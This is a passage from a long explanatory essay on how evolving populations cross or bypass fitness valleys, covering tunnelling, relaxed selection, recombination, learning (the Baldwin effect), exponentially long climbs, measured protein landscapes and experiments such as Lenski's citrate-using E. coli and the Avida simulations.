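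This depends heavily on the valley being shallow. If each part lowered fitness by 5% instead of 1%, the chance of one new copy of Part 1 taking over a herd would fall from 1 in 316 to about 1 in 210,000. *Peak shifts and extinction under sex-specific selection* concludes that drift alone moves populations between peaks with "exceptional rarity", and only when selection is very weak and populations are small. The herds also have to be almost completely separate, because by a standard rule of thumb, about one migrant per generation is enough to stop groups from drifting far apart genetically.

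Jerry Coyne, Nick Barton and Michael Turelli published an influential critique of the theory in 1997. They accepted that the first two phases can happen, but argued that populations can often move between peaks without drift, and they thought the third phase was the weakest. A migrant with a complete eye would pass it on whole in an asexual species, but in a sexual species it mates with an eyeless local, and many of its descendants inherit only one or two parts, which are worse than none. The rest of the species therefore faces the same valley that the first group crossed. Coyne and his colleagues also found few observations in nature that the whole three-phase process explained better than ordinary selection in a large population.

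In a 1998 reply, Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight pointed to field studies in which local groups often die out and colonists replace them, which creates the kind of subdivision Wright had in mind. They also argued that drift in a small group can expose useful genetic differences to selection. A gene's effect may depend on other genes, and when drift makes those other genes uniform within a group, the effect becomes consistent enough for selection to act on it.

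The reply makes a good case that subdivision affects evolution, but it doesn't show that species often cross valleys by the mechanism Wright proposed. The inference about intelligence depends less on this dispute than it would have in Wright's time, because large populations can cross by stochastic tunnelling instead.

### Whether enough time guarantees the best peak

Alexander makes two separate claims about evolution under relaxed competition: that it is guaranteed to find the best design eventually, and that it will mostly stay there.

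Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, found an exact analogy between certain models of evolution and the physics of heat. It holds when mutations are so rare that each one either fixes or dies out before the next arrives. A population then moves from one genotype to another, occasionally downhill, and over a very long time the share of time it spends at each genotype settles into a fixed distribution. *Evolution of new regulatory functions on biophysically realistic fitness landscapes* gives this share as proportional to

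*P*₀ × e^(2*NF*),

where *F* is the logarithm of the genotype's fitness and *P*₀ is the share of time the population would spend there under mutation and drift alone. Population size plays the role of an inverse temperature. In a small, "hot" population, drift moves the genotype around almost freely, while a large, "cold" one remains near the peaks.

The first half of the guarantee holds in these models. *Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites* notes that there is a nonzero chance of getting from any sequence to any other in finite time, so a population will visit the best one if it has long enough. But the wait can be too long to matter in practice. In a population of 10,000 eyeless animals, fixing Part 1 by drift would take about 4 × 10⁸⁹ generations. Tunnelling is far quicker, but a three-mutation crossing could still take longer than the Earth has existed.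 The guarantee also requires the landscape to stay the same throughout, but all environments change.

Whether the population would mostly stay at the best design depends on *P*₀ as well as on fitness. Many genotypes can produce the same trait, and *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution* describes how this biases evolution towards traits that more sequences encode. Suppose that genotypes for blindness outnumber genotypes for a complete eye by a million to one, that mutation is equally likely to produce any of them, and that the eye raises fitness by 10%. A population of 100 would still have eyes more than 99% of the time. A population of 10 would almost always be blind, because selection would be too weak to outweigh the difference in numbers.

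Dividing *F* by ten has the same effect in this formula as dividing *N* by ten. So if selection on the population of 100 became ten times weaker, it too would almost always be blind. Weaker selection can bring a population to a better peak sooner, but in the long run it always makes the population spend less of its time there.

### Slack and group selection

Alexander describes slack as a group selection problem, in which a trait could benefit a group but put the individuals who have it at a disadvantage within that group. He argues that a species with slack would eventually evolve eyes, but an individual that competed less hard would lose. He compares this to a planet where a solar flare kills every unshielded animal once in an eon. Shields require 1% more energy, so unshielded animals take over between flares, and the species keeps suffering mass deaths that a little extra energy could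 have prevented.

This analysis explains why individuals rarely evolve restraint, which is a different question from the one about eyes. Selection can relax without any individual holding back, as in the simulations with ten environments or in a patient with a weak immune system. In Alexander's own examples of lower evolutionary pressure, such as natural disasters and whale carcasses that feed whatever lives nearby, the cause also comes from outside the species.

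Competition between groups would not easily produce slack either. A group with many half-finished eyes is worse off than a group with none until one of its members has a complete eye. In the three-mutation example, that takes 20 million generations even under relaxed selection. Selection among groups, like selection among individuals, acts on current differences, so it would favour the groups without slack for nearly all of that time.

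Group selection itself is more effective than Alexander suggests, at least in the laboratory. In 1976 Wade reported an experiment in which he selected some groups of flour beetles for large numbers and others for small numbers. After nine rounds, the large-number groups averaged 178 beetles and the small-number groups 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Alexander uses the experiment to rule out restraint through lower fertility, saying that the scientists hoped for smaller families and got cannibals instead. A reader has since published a correction. Some of the small-number groups did eat more of their young than unselected beetles did, but others developed more slowly or had fewer offspring.

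But Wade himself chose which groups survived, based on how many members they had. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, group selection works best when groups are small, consist of close relatives, and rarely exchange migrants, and when failed groups leave no survivors to breed elsewhere. Most biologists consider that combination too rare in nature to explain much cooperation, though the debate continues.

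### What weaker selection costs

Selection that is too weak to remove unfinished eyes will usually be too weak to remove other mildly harmful mutations. Suppose each newborn has a 10% chance of carrying a new mutation that lowers fitness by 1%. With selection at full strength, the average animal eventually carries ten of these mutations, which leaves it about 90% as fit as an animal with none. With selection at one-tenth strength, the average rises to 100 over a few thousand generations. If selection then returned to full strength, the average animal would be only about 37% as fit as one with none. The mutations would build up long before the population completed the three-mutation crossing that weaker selection might allow, which takes millions of generations.

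Existing adaptations can also shrink or disappear after the selection that maintained them weakens. Lahti (2009) reviews examples, such as the bony armour of sticklebacks, a small fish. In gorilla troops, the highest-ranking male fathers most of the young, so sperm from different males rarely compete. *Pervasive relaxed selection on spermatogenesis genes* (Bowman, Silva and colleagues, 2026) finds relaxed selection on the genes that gorillas use to make sperm. Gorillas produce sperm poorly, probably because harmful mutations have accumulated in these genes.

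According to an article from SMBE, the Society for Molecular Biology and Evolution, chance changes largely govern how traits decay once selection relaxes, but losing a trait can also be beneficial. Cave animals that lose their eyes may save energy, in which case selection favours the loss.

Short periods of relaxed selection do less damage than long ones, but also help a crossing less. The recolonisation that Alexander imagines after a disaster lasts dozens of generations. Over 50 generations, a 1% disadvantage reduces the expected size of a family of carriers by only about 40%, so removing the disadvantage for that long less than doubles the family's expected size. Relaxed selection would have to last much longer, or recur many times, to have much effect on the rate of crossing.

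Mutations that accumulate under relaxed selection are sometimes useful later. *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* describes the possibility that they provide material for new complex traits. In *A role for relaxed selection in the evolution of the language capacity*, Deacon (2010) makes the related proposal that relaxed selection contributed to the human ability to learn language. If he is right, part of human intelligence evolved because competition was weaker for a time, though that need not have involved crossing a fitness valley.

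## Routes around a valley, and how long they are

The eyeless animals can evolve an eye only by first losing fitness, but real populations often have other routes. A genotype has thousands of neighbours, environments change, genes duplicate, parents mix their genes, and animals learn. Any of these can make a valley easier to cross or let a population avoid it, but some of the detours are very long.

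### Extra dimensions

Rogers's map of bird beaks has two dimensions, so only a few directions lead away from the lower peak. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid. A chain of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours that differ from it in one place, and it is a peak only if none of them is fitter. An apparent peak on a two-dimensional map may be a point on a ridge that continues in some other direction.

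The biologist John Maynard Smith put this argument in mathematical form in 1970. Krug (2019) explains the model in *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes*. Every protein has *n* neighbours, and a fraction *p* of all proteins work. If *pn* is greater than 1, a working protein has on average more than one working neighbour, and a large share of the working proteins probably form a single connected network. A chain of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, so the condition is met if more than one protein in 1,900 works. Working proteins are probably much rarer than that overall, but they cluster, because a small change often leaves a protein working.

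Biologists call such a network a neutral network when its genotypes are equally fit. A population can drift along it without losing fitness, and different parts of it border on different new designs. Andreas Wagner has studied these networks in proteins and RNA. Sergey Gavrilets argued in the 1990s that a landscape with thousands of dimensions is more like a flat sheet with holes than a mountain range, and that populations travel around the holes.

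Drifting is slow, though. Suppose a gene has 1,000 letters, each letter mutates once in 100 million births, and one mutation in ten has no effect on fitness. Neutral mutations reach fixation as fast as they arise, so the gene takes one neutral step about every million generations. Thousands of an animal's genes drift at the same time, but a detour that requires ten particular steps in one gene could easily outlast the lineage.

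Extra dimensions also create uphill paths. Krug reviews models in which every genotype has a random fitness between 0 and 1. The table shows the highest fitness a population can start at and still have an uphill path to the best genotype, when the starting and best genotypes differ at every site and there are very many sites.

| Mutations available at each site | Highest starting fitness with a likely uphill path |
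|---|---|
| One change, never reversed | close to 0 |
| One change, which may reverse | 0.12 |
| Any of the four DNA letters | 0.49 |
| Any of the 20 amino acids | 0.84 |

When each site can hold any of 20 amino acids, even a genotype fitter than 80% of the others probably has an uphill path to the fittest one. But a helpful mutation can spread whether or not it lies on that path. Krug notes that on a random landscape with two variants per site, a population in which helpful mutations spread as they arise stops at a local peak after about ln(*L*) steps, where *L* is the number of sites. That is about seven steps for 1,000 sites.

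Real landscapes are smoother than random ones, which allows longer climbs but doesn't guarantee a path to the best genotype. In one model in Krug's review, genes interact only within small separate groups. If the groups are pairs and the population starts with the wrong variant of every gene, each pair has a one-in-three chance of being stuck because changing either gene alone does harm. With 20 pairs, the chance that none is stuck is about 1 in 3,300, yet on average two-thirds of the pairs reach their best state. So a population can be very unlikely to reach the highest peak and still end up with a mostly good design.

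### Environments that change

A fitness landscape describes one environment, and when the environment changes, a valley can temporarily become an upward slope. Suppose Part 1 of the eye normally lowers fitness by 1% but raises it by 1% during one period of 500 generations. A family of carriers that starts at the beginning of this period grows about 150-fold on average by the end of it, then takes hundreds of generations to shrink. In total, the family contains about 30,000 animals, compared with 100 without the favorable period, so it has about 300 times as many chances to produce Part 2. If the favorable period lasted 2,000 generations, Part 1 could reach fixation.

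In the model of *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment*, a variant's long-run growth depends on its average fitness over the whole environmental cycle. A variant that loses more in bad phases than it gains in good ones eventually disappears, so the population can cross the valley only if the next mutation arrives before then. The environmental change also has to favour the right intermediate and leave the far peak in place.

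Something similar happens when an unfinished design has a different use. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm long before any of them flew. Nobody can predict how often the parts of a better design would have had other uses.

### Spare genes and larger mutations

Copying errors sometimes leave a chromosome with two copies of a gene. One copy can keep doing the old job while the other accumulates mutations that would have harmed an animal with only one. The geneticist Susumu Ohno made the idea prominent in 1970. In the evolution of human colour vision, for example, a gene for a light-sensitive pigment duplicated in an ancestor, and the two copies diverged until one's pigment responded best to reddish light and the other's to green.

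Duplicating a gene turns a valley into something closer to a plateau, but selection no longer protects the spare copy, so it can break before it gains useful mutations. Human DNA contains thousands of broken copies. At the rates used earlier, an exact change to one letter happens once in 100 million births, and a mutation that breaks the gene happens once in 100,000. A spare copy that needs one exact change therefore has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting it before breaking. If it needs two, the chance is about one in 500,000.

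A single mutation event sometimes changes several letters of DNA at once, which lets a population cross a narrow valley in one step. For a two-mutation valley, tunnelling produces double mutants at a rate of μ²/δ per birth. If a fraction *f* of the mutations at the first site also make the required change at the second, they produce double mutants at a rate of *f*μ, which is faster when *f* is greater than μ/δ. If μ is 10⁻⁸ and the first mutation alone lowers fitness by 1%, *f* only has to exceed one in a million. A few per cent of new mutations in humans probably occur in clusters, so this may well be the main way across when the two letters are close together. It doesn't help when the mutations are in genes far apart.

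### Mixing genes

Weissman and colleagues calculated when the mixing of genes in a sexual species speeds up or slows down a two-mutation crossing, again for haploid populations. Their recombination rate, *r*, is the chance that an offspring inherits one of the two genes from each parent. It ranges from almost zero for neighbouring genes to 0.5 for genes on different chromosomes.

When a double mutant first appears, nearly all its potential mates lack both mutations. Selection increases the new combination by a fraction *s* per generation, and mating breaks up a fraction *r*, so it spreads by itself only if *s* is greater than *r*. Crossing is usually fastest when *r* is about half of *s*, because single mutants then mate with each other fairly often and the combination can still spread. In one example, with a population of 100 million, a 5% advantage for the double mutant and a 0.005% disadvantage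 for each single mutation, this rate made the crossing about 20 times faster than in an asexual population. Higher rates made it up to about 200 times slower.

Recombination makes deeper valleys much harder to cross. If *r* is well above *s*, selection favours the two mutations only when both are common enough to meet regularly. For single mutations that each reduce fitness by 1% and a combination that raises it by 10%, the condition in the paper implies that each mutation must reach about 17% of the population, and only drift can take it that far. Leaving out constants, Weissman and colleagues put the natural logarithm of the wait at *N*δ²/*s*, which is 10 for a population of 10,000 and 100 for one of 100,000. The larger population would therefore wait something like 10³⁹ times longer, whereas in an asexual species it would cross sooner.

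In humans, recombination separates two sites a million letters apart in roughly 1% of cases. A combination of mutations that raises fitness by 10% would therefore stay together only if its parts lay within about ten million letters of each other, in a genome of three billion. For a combination that raises fitness by 1%, the limit is about a million. Genes that affect the brain are scattered over all the chromosomes, so for valleys that lower fitness substantially, the waiting times given earlier for asexual populations are probably too short for an animal like us.

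Other models agree on the rate at which recombination starts to hinder valley crossing. *FFPopSim* (2012), which presents a program for simulating evolution, includes a simulation of a valley four mutations wide that became essentially impossible to cross once the recombination rate exceeded the fitness benefit of the final genotype. *Exploring the effect of sex on an empirical fitness landscape* (2008) used a landscape built from measured fitness values and found that recombination mostly hindered escape from a local peak, though a well-tuned rate helped slightly when mutations were rare.

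The recombination rate, *r*, matters less for crossing shallow valleys. With nearly neutral single mutations in a population of 100,000, Weissman and colleagues found that the wait varied only about twofold as *r* varied over seven orders of magnitude. They suggest that recombination may still increase the total number of crossings, since even asexual populations rarely cross the deep valleys.

### Hidden variation

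Some mutations have almost no effect until conditions change. In fruit flies, the protein Hsp90 helps other proteins work normally, which masks many genetic differences between flies. Under stress it no longer masks them, and flies with unusual bodies appear. Biologists call such a mechanism an evolutionary capacitor because it stores variation and releases it later. *Q&A*, an explainer on evolutionary capacitance, points out that recessive variants can also stay hidden, because they have little effect in an animal with only one copy.

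In *Cryptic Genetic Variation Can Make Irreducible Complexity a Common Mode of Adaptation*, Trotter, Weissman and colleagues (2013) modelled what happens when an environmental change reveals many such hidden mutations at once. Selection against these mutations was weak while they were hidden, so some have become fairly common, perhaps common enough to occur together regularly in the same animals. There are also many possible combinations, since 200 hidden mutations can form almost 65 million sets of four.

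The paper simulates diploid, sexually reproducing populations and valleys up to four mutations wide. Each wide valley remained harder to cross than a narrow one, but the much larger number of possible four-mutation combinations could outweigh this difficulty. With a large enough supply of mutations, most adaptations that spread required two or more mutations that were each harmful alone once revealed. For the fruit fly, Trotter and colleagues estimate that about 100 million combinations of four mutations are available after one event that reveals hidden mutations.

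The result depends on how often a random combination of mutations is useful. The model gives every combination the same small chance of being an improvement, whether it contains one mutation or four. Trotter and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion could fail if each added mutation reduced this chance by many orders of magnitude. That might well be the case for something as intricate as a brain. They also assume an effective population of a million flies, whereas a common estimate for our ancestors is about 10,000, which would supply about a hundredth as many mutations.

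Experiments give the general idea some support. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes one in which researchers let mutations build up in a bacterial gene for a yellow fluorescent protein, under conditions where the mutations did not affect the protein's function. Populations with this hidden variation were better at evolving green fluorescence afterwards. This shows that hidden variation can speed up adaptation, though the adaptation may not have involved crossing a valley.

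Trotter and colleagues calculate the chance of reaching any one of a huge number of peaks, not a particular peak. So a lineage could cross valleys regularly and still never reach a particular better brain design.

### Learning

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed how learning could help evolution on a fitness landscape with a single isolated peak. They were testing the Baldwin effect, an idea from the 1890s that learned behaviour can guide evolution without being inherited. In their model, an animal has 20 possible connections in its brain, each controlled by one gene, and benefits only if all 20 are right. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to set them, and all but one are equally useless.

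Each gene comes in three forms. One sets its connection correctly, another sets it wrongly, and the third, written "?", leaves the connection to learning. The animal tries random settings for its ? connections, up to 1,000 times in its life, and stops when it finds the right combination. Its fitness is

1 + 19 × (trials left) / 1,000,

so it ranges from 1 for an animal that never succeeds to 20 for one born with all the connections right. Offspring inherit the genes but none of the learning.

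An animal with even one wrong gene can never succeed. For the others, the formula gives the following average fitness.

| Genes left to learning (the rest correct) | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20 |

Without learning, an animal with 19 correct genes is no fitter than one with none. Learning gives the isolated peak a slope, since each additional correct gene shortens the search. The slope is nearly flat at the top because an animal with only a few connections left to learn finds them almost at once.

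The simulated population started with 1,000 animals. A quarter of their genes were correct, a quarter were wrong and half were ?, so only about three animals had no wrong genes. Their descendants soon took over the population. *How to Shift Bias* gives the average fitness after 50 generations as about 11.6, compared with an expected 1 without learning. Wrong genes disappeared, but many ? genes remained, as the flat top of the slope would suggest. Hinton and Nowlan concluded that a learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as producing a new animal.

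Evolution without learning can sometimes solve the problem, although Hinton and Nowlan reported that it never did. In *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) ran 100 simulations of a sexual population of 1,000 without learning, in which each gene started with an even chance of being correct. The right genotype reached fixation within 150 generations in 14 of them. With about 10,000 animals or more, success was almost certain. Under Hinton and Nowlan's own mating rule, an animal with the right genotype leaves, on average, slightly more than one offspring that also has it. This contradicts their argument that mating would break up the good combination faster than selection could spread it.

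That correction depends on close linkage between the genes and an enormous fitness advantage. Even though the right genotype is 20 times as fit as any other, Santos and colleagues calculate that it would fail to spread if recombination between neighbouring genes exceeded about 16%. If the genes were on different chromosomes, Hinton and Nowlan would have been right. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) reports that later studies mostly tracked the frequencies of gene variants rather than the chance that the right genotype would take over, which may partly explain why the mistake lasted.

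Santos and colleagues repeat Richard Belew's objection that Hinton and Nowlan chose their numbers very carefully. An average animal in their model leaves ten connections to learning, which gives 1,024 combinations, and it gets 1,000 trials. With 30 genes and the same number of trials, even an unlimited population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations. So learning widens the target around a peak by a limited amount, and evolution still can't reach a peak that is sufficiently isolated.

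The animal must also recognise when it has succeeded, as Hinton and Nowlan say in a footnote. The mechanism is therefore plausible for skills and for brain wiring that an animal can test within its lifetime. It seems less able to help evolution find a better way of learning, because an animal can't try out a different learning mechanism and keep it if it works.

### Long climbs without valleys

A population may also fail to reach a peak because the climb is too long, even when no valley stands in the way. Artem Kaznatcheev of Utrecht University has developed this argument with several colleagues, using the theory of which problems computers can solve efficiently.

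It relies on sign epistasis, which is epistasis strong enough to make a harmful mutation helpful or a helpful one harmful. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) give a small landscape with three genes, here called A, B and C, in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*. These are the fitness scores, in arbitrary units.

| Mutations present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
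| A | −1 |
| B | −3 |
| C | 1 |
| A and B | −2 |
| A and C | 0 |
| B and C | 2 |
| A, B and C | 3 |

In a population with none of the three mutations, A and B are each harmful, but C is beneficial. Once C is present, B becomes beneficial, and once C and B are both present, A does too. Of the six possible orders, only C, B, A increases fitness at every step, but a population that follows it never goes through a valley.

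Now suppose the population starts with A and B. Adding C would take it to the peak in one step. But losing B also raises fitness, from −2 to −1, and then losing A raises it to 0. From there the population needs three more steps to add C, B and A, so it takes five uphill steps to reach a genotype that was one mutation away. With more genes, a route can include many such reversals.

How long a climb can be depends on which genes interact. In the example, A interacts with B and B with C, forming a chain. *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints* (Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons, 2019) proved that when each gene has two variants and the interactions form a chain or a branching tree, a climb takes at most about *n*²/2 steps for *n* genes, or about 500,000 steps for 1,000 genes. Slightly more complex patterns of interaction allow climbs whose length grows exponentially with the number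 of genes, although a population that always takes the steepest step may avoid them.

Kaznatcheev and Volgering construct landscapes on which every uphill path from a certain starting point is exponentially long. Their design, which they call "controlled doubling", joins blocks of eight genes into a chain. If each block roughly doubles the climb, 50 blocks (400 genes) would require about 10¹⁵ steps. Extra dimensions can create such long climbs as well as remove them. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) shows that adding a single gene that connects two easy landscapes can make climbs exponentially long.

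These constructions are proofs about particular landscapes and require no unproven assumption. A broader claim assumes that two classes of computational problem, FP and PLS, are different, as most researchers believe. Under that assumption, if genes can interact in any pattern of pairs, no efficient method can find even a local peak on every landscape. A method is efficient if the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of genes. The claim would cover tunnelling, recombination, learning and human engineers, as long as a computer could simulate them efficiently.

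Engineers could still have an advantage on some landscapes. Kaznatcheev and Volgering note that efficient algorithms exist for finding the highest peak when the interactions are sparse in a certain sense, and their own landscapes, on which climbing is exponentially slow, meet that condition. A planner who knew all the interactions could find the highest peak in a reasonable time, which no population that only climbs could do. This gives some support to step 4 of the inference about intelligence, though no engineer has a list of the interactions that matter for a brain.

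All these are worst cases, and there is little evidence that they occur in nature. In *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter*, Kaznatcheev (2026) himself starts by observing that searching for local peaks often works well in practice. He proves that climbs are manageable when every interaction involves at least one of a few hub genes. With 1,000 genes and five hubs, always taking the steepest step reaches a peak within about a million steps. Measured landscapes are smoother than random ones, but most cover only a handful of mutations, far too few to reveal an exponentially long climb.

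Population size, *N*, also limits how many steps of a climb selection can drive, because selection has little effect on gains much smaller than 1/*N*. If a whole climb doubles fitness, a population of 10,000 can take at most about 7,000 steps that each gain 1/*N* or more. In a climb of 10¹⁵ steps, almost all would therefore be too small for selection to matter, and the population would drift on them as if on a plateau.

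But a climb can take too long even if its length isn't exponential. If each of those 7,000 steps had to wait for one particular mutation, with μ at 10⁻⁵, a step would take about 43,000 generations and the whole climb about 300 million. The same population needs only 220 million generations to tunnel through the three-mutation valley. So even if populations usually found a way around valleys, humans would not necessarily be close to an optimum.

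## What experiments and genomes show about valley crossing

The waiting times worked out so far depend on assumed fitness losses at each intermediate stage. Biologists can now measure those losses for a short stretch of a gene by making and testing every combination of a few mutations. They have also watched microbes evolve new abilities, and searched animals' genomes and bodies for signs of valleys that lineages crossed or failed to cross.

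### Measured landscapes

Some bacteria survive penicillin and related antibiotics by making an enzyme that breaks down the drugs. With five mutations in the gene for one such enzyme, bacteria can withstand about 4,100 micrograms per millilitre of the antibiotic cefotaxime, up from 0.088. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) built all 32 combinations of these mutations and measured the resistance of each. The five mutations can arise in 120 orders, and resistance rises at every step in only 18 of them.

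One mutation makes the enzyme more stable but slightly slower, which does not by itself increase resistance to cefotaxime. It becomes useful once the enzyme has a different mutation that speeds up the attack on the drug but makes the enzyme less stable.

Many of the 102 closed orders contain no valley. Weinreich and colleagues treat an order as closed if any step fails to raise resistance, including steps that have no measurable effect. By their measurements, 58 of the 102 orders contain flat steps but no downhill ones, so a population could drift through them, though slowly. The other 44 involve a loss of resistance, and some of those losses are close to the limit of what the experiment could detect. A population could not get stuck on this landscape, because every combination except the best has at least one neighbour with higher resistance.

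That experiment allowed only two versions of each site, so it couldn't reveal a detour through a third. Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, looked for such detours in GB1, part of a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. They made all 160,000 combinations of the 20 amino acids at four sites and measured how well each variant folded and bound. When they considered only direct routes from the natural protein to a better one with all four sites changed, between 1 and 12 of the 24 possible orders ran uphill. (This was in the 29 cases where the better protein was the only peak.)

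Wu and colleagues then examined about 20,000 pairs of mutations in which each mutation did harm alone but the two together helped, which is the smallest possible valley. More than 40% of these valleys had an uphill detour that temporarily used another amino acid at one of the two sites. Fewer than 20% had an uphill detour through a temporary mutation at a different site. Over the whole landscape, 34% of variants had direct uphill paths to all 15 peaks higher than the natural protein, and 93% had uphill paths to all of them when detours were allowed. This is good evidence for the argument from extra dimensions, at least within one small protein. The team chose sites that interact unusually strongly, so valleys should have been common there. In nature, a single DNA change can produce only about a third of the other amino acids, but detours still helped considerably when the team accounted for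 this limit.

*How far can you go?*, a review of protein landscapes, points out that the best GB1 variant is nearly nine times as fit as the natural protein, and that the 15 best variants don't share any of the natural protein's amino acids at the four sites. But "fitness" in this experiment means folding and binding in a test tube, and the bacteria may never have needed the protein to bind more tightly, so the result doesn't show that evolution missed a much better design only four changes away.

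In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) edited nine DNA letters in the DHFR gene of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The gene encodes an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. They measured the fitness of more than 260,000 versions by letting living cells that carried them compete in the presence of the drug. The part of the landscape they analysed has 514 peaks, only 74 of them high. Even so, 76.5% of a million simulated populations climbed to a high peak, usually in five or six steps. Most didn't need detours because there were many direct uphill routes.

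But those populations started from random points, and at about 87% of the points the enzyme barely works, so most of them had many ways to improve. A species that has been adapting for millions of years probably starts near the top of some peak, and the question about brains is whether it can leave that peak. Simulated populations that reached a DHFR peak rarely escaped it within 100,000 generations.

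In *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, Li and Zhang (2025) asked whether DHFR was typical. They simulated uphill climbs on six measured landscapes, including the full DHFR data, and compared the number of peaks on each with the number on a landscape of the same size with randomly shuffled fitness values.

| Landscape | Genotypes measured | Peaks | Peaks as a share of the random case |
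|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR gene, *E. coli* | 261,382 | 4,055 | 43% |
| Start signal for protein production, *E. coli* | 197,890 | 2,388 | 27% |
| Transfer RNA gene, yeast | 4,176 | 85 | 27% |
| Fluorescent protein, sea anemone | 8,192 | 75 | 13% |
| GB1 | 149,362 | 182 | 9% |
| Spike protein, Omicron variant | 32,739 | 135 | 7% |

The chance of reaching the top 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4%, for the fluorescent protein, to 96.9%. It was about 25% even on completely random landscapes, because higher peaks tend to have more uphill routes leading to them. Li and Zhang conclude that climbing is not generally as easy as it is on the DHFR landscape, and that it depends mainly on the number of peaks. They also note that measurement errors create false peaks, so real landscapes are probably somewhat smoother than the measured ones.

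Peak counts depend heavily on how researchers treat missing data. For GB1, Wu and colleagues estimated the fitness of the variants they couldn't measure and found 30 peaks. Li and Zhang left those variants out and found 182, presumably in part because a variant looks like a peak when its only fitter neighbour is missing.

More recent work has mapped DNA sites where proteins turn *E. coli* genes on and off. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports between 2,154 and 2,453 peaks on each of three landscapes. Evolution can get stuck on such peaks, but only 3% to 8% of them regulate genes more strongly than the natural sequence does. Evolution therefore either avoided most of the weaker peaks or had some way to escape them.

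A valley measured in the laboratory may also not be a valley for the evolving organism. In *Mutations Elevate an Underground Pathway to a Physiologically Relevant Protopathway* (2025), *E. coli* that lacked a gene for making vitamin B6 evolved a substitute pathway through four mutations. The researchers rebuilt all the intermediates and measured their growth rates. Adding one of the mutations to the first cut growth fourfold, yet mutations in the same gene had spread through the evolving population at that stage. Growth rate was evidently an incomplete measure of fitness in the original experiment. Most of the landscapes above also rely on a substitute for fitness.

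### Populations that evolved under observation

Since 1988 Richard Lenski and his colleagues have kept 12 populations of *E. coli*, all descended from one ancestor, in flasks of dilute glucose. The flasks also contain plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take in when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to eat it. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported in 2008 that they had restarted this population many times from frozen samples. Citrate users evolved again 17 times, but only from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later, so earlier mutations must have made the ability more likely to evolve.

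The best understood of those preparatory mutations was helpful when it arose, whereas in a valley it would have been harmful. Erik Quandt and colleagues found in 2015 that this mutation, in the gene for a central metabolic enzyme, had helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a waste product. Selection had therefore favoured it for a reason unrelated to citrate, and it later helped the first, weak citrate users survive.

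The bacteria first became able to use citrate when a duplication placed a transporter gene next to a DNA switch that is on when oxygen is present. Dacia Leon and colleagues (2018) added this mutation to bacteria from many points in the population's history. It was already slightly helpful in the original ancestor, but early on it had to compete with mutations that helped much more by improving growth on glucose. Some of those mutations then made the duplication harmful. Later mutations made it helpful again, and by then few easy improvements remained.

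Citrate use, one of the best-known innovations in experimental evolution, probably didn't require crossing a valley. Its evolution resembles the competition that Ochs and Desai modelled, in which a population takes the quick gain and loses access to the larger one. Intense competition did delay a valuable change, which Alexander might count in his favour, but the delay came from rival improvements rather than the death of unfinished designs. The delay also depended on the conditions. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues selected *E. coli* directly for growth on citrate and obtained citrate users within about 100 generations.

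Rogers describes a 1999 experiment in which Christina Burch and Lin Chao forced a population of viruses that infect bacteria into a fitness valley. They started each new colony from a single virus, so that chance overwhelmed selection. Eventually a harmful mutation took over and fitness fell suddenly. They then started each colony from many viruses, and fitness recovered in several small steps. Reversing the original mutation would have restored fitness in one jump, so the population must have climbed out by a different route.

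The virus crossed by sequential fixation, in a population that repeatedly shrank to a single individual. Few natural populations would survive that, and larger populations rarely cross this way. The virus also ended up about as fit as it started, so the experiment shows that a crossing is possible, but not that it leads to higher fitness.

Researchers have used software for controlled tests of whether harmful mutations help in the long run. In a system called Avida, short computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time, earning more by performing logical operations. Lenski and colleagues (2003) found that 23 of 50 populations evolved the most complex rewarded operation when simpler ones were also rewarded, but none of 50 did when only the complex one was rewarded. In one lineage they traced step by step, 18 of the 111 mutations leading to the complex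 operation were harmful when they appeared.

That alone doesn't show that the harmful mutations were necessary, since they may have been incidental. To test this, Arthur Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) compared ordinary Avida populations with ones in which the software blocked every harmful mutation. In the long run the ordinary populations became significantly fitter, because some harmful mutations were steps toward complex operations. The advantage shrank or vanished when the mutation rate was much higher or much lower, but remained when the programs could exchange parts of their code. When the software blocked neutral mutations instead, pairs of harmful and compensating mutations partly made up for the missing neutral ones.

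This is the most direct evidence that valley crossing can affect how good a design evolution finds. Its weakness is that people designed the fitness landscape. Avida programs also mutate far more often at each site than animals do, and in the theory of tunnelling the mutation rate matters more than any other quantity. *Scientific discovery as a combinatorial optimisation problem* cites another computer study in which almost a third of improved variants arose through less fit intermediates, so Avida may not be unusual among simulations.

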